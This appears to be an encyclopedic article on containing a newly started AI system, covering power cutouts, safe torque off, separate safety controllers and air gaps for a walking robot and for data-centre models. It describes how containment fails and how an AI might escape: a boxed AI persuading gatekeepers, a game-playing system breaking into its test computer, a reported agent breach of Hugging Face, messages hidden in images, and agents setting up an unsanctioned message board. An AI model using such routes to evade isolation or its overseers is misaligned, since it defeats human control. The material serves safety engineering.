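# Containing a newly started AI system: physical isolation, manual power cutouts and kill switches

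## What is being contained, and why the first start matters

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping it from causing harm while it is untested and people are finding out how it behaves. Most of the practical measures come from factories and laboratories. Engineers keep the computer that runs the AI separate from other computers and from the machine it would control. They also fit hand-operated switches that cut the power, and give a person a control that stops everything. These precautions matter most at the first start, because nobody has yet seen the system run.

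Physically, containing an AI system means containing a computer. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using examples until a computer can use them to turn inputs, such as camera images or text, into useful outputs, such as motor commands or more text. The numbers sit in storage and do nothing until a processor computes with them, so a model without power is inert.

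### The parts and their names

The AI core is the computer or computers that run the model, along with the storage that holds it. The chassis is the machine that the AI core drives: frame, motors, sensors and battery. Both are everyday engineering terms that don't come from a standard, and "AI core" comes at least as much from science fiction as from engineering. In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, calls a robot's body the "manipulator" and its electronics the "control system", which also includes the power source.

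An actuator is a part that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, a valve or a gripper. In equipment manuals, the word may instead mean the part of a switch that a hand presses. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, uses "actuator" for that part and "machine actuator" for the mechanism that moves the machine.

A hypothetical walking robot weighs 60 kg and is small enough for one person in the room to see all of it. It has a 48 V battery, an onboard AI computer and a radio link to the engineers' laptop. The onboard computer is the AI core, and nearly everything else is chassis. The battery feeds two branches, one to the leg motors and one to the computer. The computer sends commands to the motors over a data cable, and information leaves the robot over the radio. The engineers can therefore break four lines: motor power, computer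 power, the command cable and the radio link.

A model that a company serves from a data centre has no chassis, and its AI core is racks of servers, perhaps in several buildings. Its effects go out over the network as text, as program code that runs on other machines, or as payments. The Indian Express (2026) pointed out in an article on AI kill switches that there is no single plug to pull, because the infrastructure spans many data centres and backup systems protect the workloads against an outage. Opening a single breaker may only start the backup.

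Three kinds of switch come up repeatedly, and people often confuse their names. A manual cutout is a hand-operated device that physically breaks a power or signal line. The nearest term in US law is "energy isolating device", which eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147*, the federal rule on hazardous energy, defines as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. The definition includes manual circuit breakers and disconnect switches but excludes push buttons. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a note from a publisher of compliance guides, explains that a button typically interrupts a control circuit, and other components then have to act on the power.

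An emergency stop is a control that halts hazardous motion and stays engaged until a person resets it. Under ISO requirements, a single human action must trigger it, it must override every other function of the machine, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The design must also let a person press the button without first considering the consequences, which is difficult to achieve for a robot that falls over when its legs lose power.

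An emergency stop does not have to cut the power. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a manufacturer's guide, uses "E-Stop" to mean safely stopping dangerous movement and "E-Off" to mean shutting down an energy flow. After an emergency stop, a drive can therefore keep its supply voltage, and the AI core can keep computing. However, a European Commission document on machinery records that people also use the supply disconnecting device, a kind of manual cutout, as an emergency stop.

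A kill switch is any control that lets a person shut down a whole system, including its computing. On the walking robot, it would have to disconnect both branches of the battery. Lawmakers use the term more loosely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the "kill switch" in a bill now before the US Congress is a range of abilities, from restricting users to a full shutdown.

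### From Turing's power switch to the sealed box

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised the possibility that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He gave this supposition half a sentence, and argued that humanity would feel humbled even if it could turn the machines off. He did not discuss who would turn off the power or how they would know when to do so.

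Another passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?* bears more directly on a first start. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical computer, could do whatever people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what its orders make it do, but he said the people who give the orders need not know what will result, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination.

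Later writers focused on confinement rather than off switches. In an "AI box", the system runs on a sealed computer, and its only contact with the world is a gatekeeper, a person who reads its output and may type back. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a role-play in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability across most tasks.) He persuaded the people playing his gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. A game between people is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that the gatekeeper is one of the weaker parts of the containment.

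Yampolskiy's earlier work proposes restricting the system's output to a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that it has little opportunity to persuade anyone. The restriction also leaves little room for useful work, and Babcock and colleagues concede that developers would find such a system much harder to build and study.

They also disagreed with some commentators who were reassured by the off switch. They accepted that current software is easy to interrupt by powering down the hardware, but said a system that understands its situation could look for ways around that. They also thought an air gap, which removes every wired and wireless data connection to other computers, was not enough, because it doesn't protect the test results or the test hardware from tampering. The full container they outlined has several further parts.

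### What is different about a first start

Babcock and colleagues expected the first human-level system to appear in an experiment, possibly by surprise, from a design meant for a narrower task. The experimenters might therefore not have taken the necessary precautions. Testing is also the main way to learn what such a system will do, but "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

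Their example is a very capable system whose only objective is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in its four-byte field. If the test software copies the score into a wider field before passing it to the AI, the AI could get a higher score, but only by breaking out of the game and into the computer that runs the test.

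This became harder to treat as only a thought experiment in July 2026, when the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, so the attempt was no surprise, but its effects should not have reached a real company.

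Most first starts carry more ordinary risks, one of which is that the machine has no operating record. If a robot has started 300 times without a fault, and the starts were alike, an engineer can claim with about 95% confidence that fewer than one start in a hundred goes wrong. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, the chance of 300 clean starts would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Before the first start, there is no record from which to estimate a failure rate. Installing a new model in an old robot resets the count to zero for everything the model decides, though the wiring's record still applies.

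The first start can also expose wiring and software faults at the same time. OSHA warns that design and installation errors come to light during assembly, installation and testing, and that connection errors may stay hidden until the initial test. Suppose the walking robot's left knee snaps straight at power-on. Somebody may have swapped two leads on the joint's position sensor, so that every correction pushes the joint further the wrong way. A programmer may have reversed a sign, with the same result. Or the model may have commanded the movement. These causes look identical to a person standing two metres away, and two of them may be present at once.

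An older edition of OSHA's manual cites studies in Sweden and Japan which indicate that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup, adjustment or repair, rather than normal operation. This evidence is limited, because the edition covers only fixed industrial robots and "many" does not give a rate. People also tend to stand closer to a robot while they set it up, which may explain much of the pattern. Whether or not it does, it makes sense to clear the floor before a first start.

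A learned controller is also harder to check than a conventional program, in which an engineer can find and read the line that limits the speed of the knee. The learned controller's behaviour depends instead on millions or billions of numbers that mean very little individually, so engineers have to feed it inputs and watch what comes out. They can do much of this in simulation before the first start, but simulation won't reveal faults in the physical robot, such as loose connectors.

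Even conventional robots can surprise people. OSHA notes that their movements are predictable while the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, but that a complex program may contain movements so infrequent that workers do not expect them. The surroundings of a walking robot with a camera rarely stay the same.

### Preventing, limiting and ending

A safety measure can prevent a harmful effect, limit its size, or end it after it has begun. These three approaches differ mainly in how much has to work correctly at the critical moment.

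Engineers can prevent a kick simply by disconnecting the motors from both the battery and the AI core. The knee then cannot kick, whatever the model computes and whether or not anybody is watching.

A limit reduces the effect but does not prevent it. At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the 60 kg robot has ½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.5 m/s it has 7.5 joules, one ninth as much. The robot can still walk into somebody, and the speed limit is only useful if something other than the AI core enforces it.

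To stop an effect, a person must notice it, decide to act and reach the switch, and the switch must then work. The robot travels 1.5 metres for every second this takes.

| Measure | On the walking robot | For a model in a data centre | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Unplug the command cable, remove the radio | Remove data connections to outside computers | Prevents |
| Cap on speed or resources | Walk slowly, on a short tether | Allow few processors and few users | Limits |
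| Manual cutout | Open the motor branch of the battery | Open the supply to a row of servers | Prevents if open before the start, ends if opened during the run |
| Emergency stop | Halt the joints; the AI core may keep running | No motion to halt | Ends motion |
| Kill switch | Open both branches of the battery | Shut down every server that runs the model | Ends the whole operation |

The manual cutout appears twice in the table because its effect depends on when somebody uses it. Engineers can open the switch to end a bad run, but they could have prevented the run by leaving the switch open from the start. This is why, in a staged start, they begin with every line disconnected and reconnect one at a time.

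Isolation prevents only what would have passed through the disconnected line. If the robot's command cable is unplugged, the model cannot make the robot walk, but the robot can still transmit if its radio is in place.

In its machinery standards, ISO classes an emergency stop as a complementary measure, forbids its use as a substitute for other safeguards, and does not count it as protection against an unexpected start-up. Much the same reasoning applies to a kill switch, which does nothing until somebody operates it.

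A kill switch is also more effective on some systems than on others. Cutting power to the robot's motors stops its legs from driving, and the only remaining danger is the fall. Shutting down a server does not recall a message it has already sent, or delete a copy of the model that has reached another computer. The more a system's effects can outlast a shutdown, the more engineers have to rely on isolating it before the start.

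## Separating the AI core from its chassis

Engineers can only disconnect the lines they know about, so they first list every line through which the AI core could make something move. The wiring diagram is a starting point, but it is rarely complete because people add cables during development and forget to draw them. Following each cable by hand from the computer to its far end is more reliable. If the walking robot's computer has eleven occupied sockets and the diagram shows nine, the engineers still have two lines to identify.

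Some of these lines run to the legs, where each of the twelve joints has a motor and a drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor. Others run to a gripper, a relay board that switches accessories on and off, and the charger. A relay could start a power tool that somebody left plugged in, and a wrong charging command could overheat the battery. The core might also open an automatic door by radio, but data links need different precautions from motor cables.

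| Line | What the core could do with it | How to break it | How to prove the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor bus (data cable to the leg drives) | Move all twelve leg joints | Unplug it at the core and cap the socket | Command a small movement: no joint moves, and every drive shows a communication fault |
| Drive enable line | Allow the leg motors to produce torque | Open both channels at the safety controller | Command a small movement with the legs hanging: the joints stay limp |
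| Gripper cable | Close the fingers | Unplug it at the wrist | Command the gripper to close: the fingers stay still |
| Relay outputs | Start a tool or a lamp | Remove the output plug from the relay board | Switch on each relay in turn: a voltmeter at the accessory socket reads zero |
| Charger control | Start or raise the charging current | Unplug the control wire and switch off the charger at the wall | Command charging: a current clamp on the battery lead reads zero |
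| Service port on the drives | Change torque limits or run a motor test | Remove the cable and seal the port | List every device that the core can detect: no drive appears |

If a command produces no movement, this shows that the line is disconnected only if the same command would have moved the joint with the line connected. A typing error would also leave the joint still. Engineers therefore run each test twice, first with the line connected and then with it disconnected. For the first run, they can send the command from an ordinary laptop with a short fixed script, so that the untested model doesn't have to drive a motor to check the connection.

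A measurement is also better evidence than a status message. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a program can read whether the motors of the four-legged robot Spot have power and which emergency stops are active, but this information comes from the robot's own software, which may be faulty. Relay contacts can be misleading too. The wheeled Panther robot has a relay output for passing its emergency stop on to other devices. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* shows the contacts in the same position when the stop is active and when the robot is off, so someone who checks only the relay can't tell a stopped robot from one with a flat battery.

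### From a simulated chassis to moving motors

Engineers can work through four degrees of separation between the AI core and its chassis, rather than choosing only between a disconnected core and a walking robot. Each degree lets them test something new.

The safest option is a simulated chassis, a program that stands in for the robot. It stores the mass and length of each limb, takes the model's motor commands, calculates the movement they would cause over the next millisecond or so, and returns the readings that real sensors would give. Engineers can shove the simulated robot, freeze one of its sensors or make the floor slippery before they risk those tests on a real 60 kg robot.

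Simulation also gives engineers a lot of experience quickly. Fifty copies running at ten times normal speed for a day amount to 50 × 10 × 24 = 12,000 robot-hours. If the dangerous movement never occurs, an engineer can claim with about 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 clean starts, that it happens less than once in 4,000 hours. However, the claim covers only the simulated robot, whose friction, flexible parts and slipping feet are approximations. In a more realistic test, the model runs on the robot's actual computer, with the simulator connected to the motor bus socket. This also reveals commands that arrive late. The robot can't kick anyone at this stage, but its computer is running, and any network connection is still a risk.

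Engineers next test the real core on a bench, with the drives powered and the motor connectors unplugged. They can check how long the core takes to start, how hot it gets and whether its commands reach the right drives, but not how the robot would walk, because the sensors register no response from the legs. A controller that commands a knee to bend and measures no change will often increase the command until it reaches its limit. If somebody then plugs the motor back in, the knee jumps. Engineers should therefore switch off both the core and the drives before they touch a motor connector. The open terminals may also be live. A shock is unlikely at 48 V, but a dropped screwdriver can short-circuit the battery and burn the person who dropped it.

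The engineers then install the core in the robot, hang the robot from a support frame and connect the motors. Safe torque off stays active on every drive, so the drives receive commands but the motors can't produce torque. This is a good stage for finding wiring faults, including the knee that snaps straight at power-on. An engineer sets the core to hold a fixed posture and bends the knee 10° by hand. If the sensor shows the knee moving the other way, somebody has swapped its leads. If the reading is correct but the core commands a torque that would bend the knee further, the program probably has a reversed sign. If both are correct, the engineers should suspect the model. The remaining dangers are live voltage, the weight of the legs, and somebody releasing safe torque off too early.

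Finally, the core drives the motors at limited torque and speed. Motor torque is roughly proportional to current, so a drive that caps the current also caps the torque. If the knee motor can produce 150 newton-metres and the lower leg is 0.4 m long, the foot can push with 150 ÷ 0.4 = 375 newtons, about the weight of a 38 kg load. At a tenth of the torque, it pushes with 37.5 newtons, which most adults can hold back with one hand.

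The same cap prevents the robot from standing with bent knees. Each leg carries about 294 newtons, and if the knee is 0.1 m in front of that load, its motor has to supply about 29 N·m, but the cap allows only 15 N·m. The robot therefore has to stay on the support frame, and the engineers will lose much of the cap's protection when they raise it for walking.

Speed limits are also less strict than they look, because joint speeds add up along the leg. If the leg is straight and the hip and knee are each limited to 0.5 radians per second (about 29° per second), the hip can move the foot at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m/s and the knee can add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 m/s, for a total of 0.6 m/s.

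Some drives store these limits as ordinary settings that any computer on the motor bus, including the core, can rewrite. To check for this, an engineer plugs the laptop into the core's socket and tries to raise the limit. The drive should reject the change.

### What safe torque off does

A brushless motor turns only if current flows through its windings in the right sequence. The drive produces this sequence by switching power transistors on and off thousands of times a second. *Safe torque off function*, a chapter in a drive manufacturer's manual, explains that safe torque off disables the control voltage of these transistors. The transistors can then no longer switch, so the motor produces no torque, whatever commands the core sends.

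Schneider Electric notes that the mains voltage and the drive's internal direct-current supply both remain present during safe torque off. *Safe torque off function* warns against working on the electrical parts before isolating the drive from its supply. On the walking robot, this means opening the manual cutout before loosening a terminal.

Safe torque off gives a category 0 stop without interrupting the supply, but a motor that is already turning coasts until friction or an outside force stops it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the function's purpose as helping to prevent an unintended start, not stopping a motor.

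Gravity is one such outside force, and it may start a movement as well as end one. Suppose the hanging robot holds one leg straight out in front. If the leg weighs 8 kg and its centre of mass is 0.4 m from the hip, the motor has to supply 8 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 31 N·m to hold it there. When safe torque off removes this torque, the leg swings down. Without friction, it gains about 31 joules by the time it hangs vertically, nearly half the energy of the whole robot at walking speed. The engineers should lower the legs before activating the function, and keep people out of the way in case it has to be activated without warning.

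Lenze, a drive manufacturer, calls for additional measures such as mechanical brakes for hanging loads. Brakes take time to close, and in 0.1 seconds a freely falling load drops ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m, enough to trap a finger.

Safe torque off also can't prevent one rare electrical fault. If several power transistors fail at once, a motor with permanent magnets, the type in most walking robots, may turn slightly as its magnets line up with the current. *Safe Torque Off*, from another drive manual, gives the maximum as 180° divided by the number of poles. The physical limit is half an electrical turn, or 180° divided by the number of pole pairs. This is twice the manual's figure, so it is the safer value to use. With 14 pole pairs and a 9:1 gearbox, the joint moves at most 180 ÷ 14 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.4°. At the end of a 0.8 m leg that is about 2 cm, which could pinch somebody but is too small a movement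 to be a kick.

### The separate safety controller

A safety controller separate from the AI core should determine when the motors may produce torque. The controller is a small computer with a much simpler job than the core's. On the walking robot, it measures joint speed and body tilt and keeps the drive enable line energised while every reading is within a fixed limit. If a reading exceeds its limit or a sensor stops responding, the controller de-energises the line and the drives go to safe torque off. The core can still send commands, but they have no effect until a person resets the controller.

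The robot can move only while its drives receive an enabling voltage, so a cut wire or a dead controller also stops it. The drives described in Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* have two identical channels, and both must be energised before the drive can produce motion, so the stop still works if one channel sticks on.

The controller needs its own power supply, so that a fault in the core's supply can't disable it. Its program should be short enough for a second engineer to read line by line, which nobody can do with a learned model. To change the program, somebody should have to open a cover and plug a cable into a socket that isn't connected to the core. The core may send the controller a regular heartbeat signal, whose absence triggers a stop, but the heartbeat shows only that one program is still running. The core might send it on time while commanding a dangerous movement.

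It is less settled whether the controller also needs its own sensors. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. A conventional controller uses the same sensor readings and stops the refuelling when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the AI forecasts. Sharing sensors works if they only send data and accept no commands. On a robot, the core can often change a joint sensor's zero point or range, which could make a fast movement look slow to the safety controller. Giving the controller its own sensors avoids this problem and also prevents a single broken sensor from misleading both computers.

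The default setting of the safety board in Husarion's Panther robot can weaken the separation. The board stops the motors when communication with the onboard computer fails, and the stop stays engaged until it is reset. By default, a command from the onboard computer is enough to reset it, so an AI core on that computer could cancel its own emergency stop. Another switch position also requires someone to reset the emergency button by hand, which is better for a first start. The default setting also leaves the auxiliary power supply on after a stop, so a robot arm powered from it could keep moving.

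### How reliable the safety controller has to be

*AI at work* (2021) names ISO 13849 as one of two standards that are particularly important for machine safety and traces both back to IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by performance level, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). To find the required level, engineers estimate how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. They make this estimate as if the safety function didn't exist.

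| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

If a knee closes at full torque on an engineer's hand, 150 N·m gives a force of 150 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000 newtons five centimetres from the joint. That can crush a finger, so the severity is serious. The standard's annex suggests the lower exposure grade if people enter the danger zone no more than once in 15 minutes and for no more than a twentieth of the operating time. The engineer adjusts the knee for 20 seconds every half hour, about 1% of the time, so the lower grade applies. At full speed the knee turns at 10 radians per second and closes through 60° in about a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to pull a hand away. The required performance level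 is therefore d.

Level d allows an average probability of dangerous failure from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour. The upper end corresponds to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. If the sensors contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷, the controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and each of the twelve drives 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. If each drive instead contributes 10⁻⁷, the twelve together contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for level d even though each drive would reach it alone. The standard also sets conditions for the structure of the circuit, its ability to detect faults, and its resistance to faults that disable both channels at once.

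The result depends on what people do. If the engineer reaches into the knee every ten minutes, exposure moves to the higher grade and the required level rises to e. A low speed limit would give people time to pull away, which would lower the level required of the stop. Engineers can count this reduction only if another sufficiently reliable safety function enforces the limit.

### What current guidance says about the split

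Putting a second AI model in the safety controller would undo much of this work. Level d corresponds to safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at that level or above. The concerns include predictability, simplicity and whether anyone can verify the design. The relevant table entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, but the same concerns apply to a learned safety controller.

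The most direct guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It covers the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, which is the arrangement on the walking robot. The report contains no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company.

TR 5469 sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues describe six usage levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within the safety system, to D, where the AI is segregated and controlled well enough that it has no effect on the safety function. At level D, engineers can use existing safety standards for the rest of the system, even if they can't review that type of model with existing methods. The hydrogen forecaster fits level D well, since it only gives operators information.

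A core that drives a robot's legs is harder to classify. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A core that keeps exceeding its speed limit has such an effect because it makes the safety controller act more often. To claim level D, the engineers would need to show that the stop works just as well when the core exceeds the limit every few seconds. They can test this on the support frame with a script that repeatedly exceeds the limit.

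The report also suggests ways to arrange the parts. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents a version to safety engineers in which the AI's output passes through logic that restricts it to a safe range. A supervisor, either a person or a program, can switch to a simple backup without AI. The walking robot's safety controller follows this pattern, with safe torque off as its backup.

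Two specialists from a German occupational safety institute criticised a draft of the report in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the draft's usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system, and that it classifies AI technologies by whether they comply with safety standards that don't yet cover AI. The first objection is a good reason to make the ISO 13849-1 estimate separately. The second matters less here because the split keeps the learned model out of the safety function.

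ISO and IEC are still developing TS 22440, a technical specification whose first part sets mandatory requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, it also covers conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and engineers are meant to use it alongside existing safety standards. BSI, its British counterpart, adds that the series considers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. Kindermann (2025), a safety manager who works on these rules, said in the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that the group was moving towards requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. For a first start, configuration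 management means recording which model, program version and wiring the engineers tested, and repeating the tests when any of them changes.

Some specialists think a safety controller needs to do more than cut torque. Weißhardt, Fröhlich and Feher argue in *Safety for Humanoid Robots* that shutdown alone no longer works for two-legged robots, and propose active stabilisation with an independent safety AI as a monitor. Their company sells the product they describe, but they are right that a walking robot falls when its motors lose torque. Sharif (2026), who also runs a robot safety company, argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* for safety zones that change as people and robots move, but still wants a deterministic core underneath. He notes that ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots, is only a working draft. While the robot hangs from a frame, cutting the torque is enough and the extra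 monitor adds little. Once it walks freely, the safety controller needs a better response than letting it fall, though that response doesn't have to be learned.

### How separation fails

Most failures of separation come from a connection that nobody intended or remembered. A common one is a shared power supply. If the core and the safety controller use the same voltage converter, a sudden heavy computing load can pull the voltage down and restart the controller. To check for this, engineers switch off the core and confirm that the controller keeps running without restarting. They then run the core at full load, with the legs moving on the support frame, and record the controller's supply voltage. They should also confirm that the core's lights go out when they switch it off, because a USB cable from another board can keep it partly powered.

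If the motors and the safety controller share a ground wire, the motor current can interfere with stop signals. Suppose the motors draw 100 A and the shared wire back to the battery has a resistance of 0.01 Ω. The controller's zero point shifts by 100 × 0.01 = 1 V. Many 3.3 V circuits only treat a signal as "off" if it is below about 0.8 V, so a stop signal might no longer register. If the design is supposed to keep the two boards' grounds isolated, an engineer can check this by disconnecting the battery and measuring the resistance between the boards' negative terminals. A reading of less than an ohm means that something connects them. Aerotech avoids the problem at the drive by sending the safe torque off signal across a small gap as light.

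A forgotten maintenance connection can bypass every other precaution. For example, a programmer may connect the core to a drive's service port to update the drive's software during development, then leave the cable in place. The core can then run a motor test or raise a torque limit, even with the motor bus unplugged. Engineers can look for such connections by listing every device the core can detect, then unplugging the known cables one at a time. Each device should disappear when its cable is unplugged. They should also try to change something harmless in the safety controller, such as a text label, from each of the core's ports, and every attempt should fail.

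Bypass parts are also easy to forget. Aerotech warns that its drives may come with a small circuit board that bypasses the safe torque off circuit and lets the system run at all times. The Panther needs a jumper if no external emergency stop is fitted. The test is to open each of the enable line's two channels separately while a script holds a joint in position, and the joint must go limp both times.

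The most serious mistake is letting the core control the enable line. A programmer may connect a spare output of the core to the drives so that a test can run unattended. An engineer can find this connection by measuring the voltage on the enable line while a script turns each of the core's outputs on and off. If the voltage follows one of them, the core can enable its own drives. The Panther's default reset has a similar effect through software, which a voltmeter won't detect. To test for that, the engineers trigger a stop, have the core send its reset command followed by a small movement, and check that nothing moves until a person has reset the stop by hand.

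Even a correctly connected enable line can stay on if its insulation wears through and it touches another live wire. Lenze therefore requires protection against short circuits between safety cables outside the control cabinet. Many safety controllers also check for these short circuits while they run. They switch each channel off for about a millisecond, at different times and too briefly for the drive to react, and confirm that the pulse appears only on the correct wire. An engineer can test this check by joining the two channels with a short lead while the legs hang still. The controller should report a fault and stop the robot.

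## Separating the AI core from networks and other computers

A core that can't move the robot can still send and receive data, so the engineers also have to cut its data connections. The strictest method is an air gap, which can surround one computer or a small group working together. On the walking robot, the group might be the AI core, the drives, the safety controller and one laptop kept for the tests. Nothing in the group may have a data connection to anything outside it, so the laptop has to stay off the office network even after the day's tests are over.

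### What an air gap requires

Network cables are the easiest links to find. Engineers should remove them rather than just unplug them, because sooner or later somebody will plug in a cable that hangs next to an empty socket. Servers often have a second network socket that is easy to miss. It serves the management controller, a small computer on the main board that lets administrators control the server remotely. The controller keeps running while the server is switched off, so engineers should remove its cable too.

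Engineers should remove radios rather than disable them in software. A program with administrator rights can turn a disabled radio back on, and the AI core may have those rights. On many small computers, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth share a plug-in card held in by a single screw. If the radio is soldered to the main board, it is safer to choose a different board. Removing only the antenna isn't enough, because the radio may still work over a few metres. The walking robot's radio link to the laptop must be removed too, and a long cable can replace it while the robot hangs from its frame.

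Shared storage also links computers, though slowly. A removable drive used on the core by day and on an office computer at night can carry data in both directions. Old drives are also a problem because they may still hold deleted files. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to stop a system from reading such files in a disk's free space and from storing information between tests.

Passwords and access keys determine how far a mistake spreads. If somebody reconnects a cable to a core that still holds the key to the company's cloud account, the core can use everything that account can access. Engineers should search the core's disk for keys left over from development and choose an administrator password that isn't used anywhere else.

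A computer can transmit without a radio, because its circuits give off weak emissions that vary with the calculation. Babcock and colleagues noted that shielding against this exists but is mainly military. Exploiting the emissions would require a nearby receiver and a system that can signal on purpose, so for a walking robot this is a much smaller risk than a forgotten cable. Babcock and colleagues also expected developers to create connections to get around technical problems. An engineer who charges a phone from the core's USB socket has unintentionally connected the core to a computer with a mobile network radio.

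### Carrying data in and results out

The tests still need data. Engineers have to bring in the model, scripts and corrections, and take out the logs. If they use one memory stick for everything, it can carry anything in either direction. A more controlled routine might be:

1. An engineer prepares the file on a clean computer and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
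2. The engineer burns the file to a write-once disc.
3. A second engineer reads the disc on the laptop inside the air gap, recalculates the hash and compares the two.
4. The disc stays in the test room.
5. Results leave on a new disc as plain text or numbers, and the engineers first open them on a computer without a network connection.

A matching hash shows that a file didn't change in transit, but not that it was safe to begin with. Plain text is a better format for results than images. Babcock and colleagues warned that a capable system might hide messages in an image or use the image to attack the program that displays it.

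This is quite practical for the robot. If each of the twelve joints records three 4-byte readings a thousand times a second, the logs grow by 144,000 bytes per second, or about 0.52 GB an hour. A 4.7 GB disc holds about nine hours of logs. A model of 7 billion numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 GB and fits on a 25 GB disc. A model of a trillion numbers would need 80 of those discs, so engineers would carry in new hard drives and leave them there.

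### No link, a one-way link or a filtered link

The routine is slow. If each transfer takes half an hour and the engineers make ten corrections a day, they spend five hours on transfers. This creates pressure to install a link.

| Link | Cost in testing | Cost in updates | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody outside the group can follow the data live | Every update needs a disc and two people | Somebody carries in the wrong file or reconnects a cable |
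| One-way, outward | The receiver can't ask for lost data again | Updates still need a disc | The core can send out anything, including a copy of the model |
| One-way, inward | Results still leave on disc | Updates are fast, but the sender gets no confirmation | A harmful or faulty update gets in |
| Filtered, two-way | Little, apart from maintaining the filter | Little | A fault in the filter, or an overly generous list of permissions, opens a way out |

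A one-way link, often called a data diode, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Software changes cannot reverse the link, because the receiving end has no light source.

A one-way outward link lets people watch the readings from another room but can't carry commands back to the robot. Because the receiver can't report missing data, the transmitter has to send extra copies. At a thousand packets per second, a loss rate of one in a thousand means one missing packet every second. If the transmitter sends each packet twice and the losses are independent, one goes missing about every 17 minutes.

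The speed of an outward link also determines how quickly the model could be copied out. At one gigabit per second, copying the 14 GB model would take under two minutes. At 144,000 bytes per second, the rate required for the logs, it would take 27 hours and leave no capacity for the logs. Engineers should therefore choose the slowest link that can carry the logs, and keep the receiving computer off the network too.

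A filtered link passes traffic through another computer that blocks whatever isn't on an approved list. Developers often want one because a model that writes programs needs software to work with. OpenAI, for example, let models install certain software packages through an internally hosted service. The filter causes little inconvenience, but it is itself a program and may have faults. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that experts said after the Hugging Face breach that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities.

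A model in a data centre usually runs on one set of servers while its commands run on another computer, which complicates the choice of how to isolate it. Engineers put the second computer in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that needs at least a connection to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the AI developer's default sandbox for hacking tests, which has no internet access and only one outside connection, to the interface that programs use to reach the model. The access keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. This filtered link protects other computers from the model's commands but doesn't isolate the servers that run the model.

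For the walking robot's first start, the best choice is no link to other computers, or a link that only sends data out if people need to watch from another room. Updating by disc adds less delay than it seems to, because engineers have to repeat the safety tests after each change anyway.

### Earlier plans for a container

Besides cutting outside connections, the container that Babcock and colleagues outlined in 2016 was meant to keep the system from altering its own logs and to shut it down if it explored parts of the computer it had no reason to use. It was also meant to let engineers repeat any run exactly and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and to stop experiments on the same hardware from exchanging information. This last requirement became relevant in 2026, when a message board emerged among OpenAI's agents even though the company had not enabled communication between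 agents in many of its training environments.

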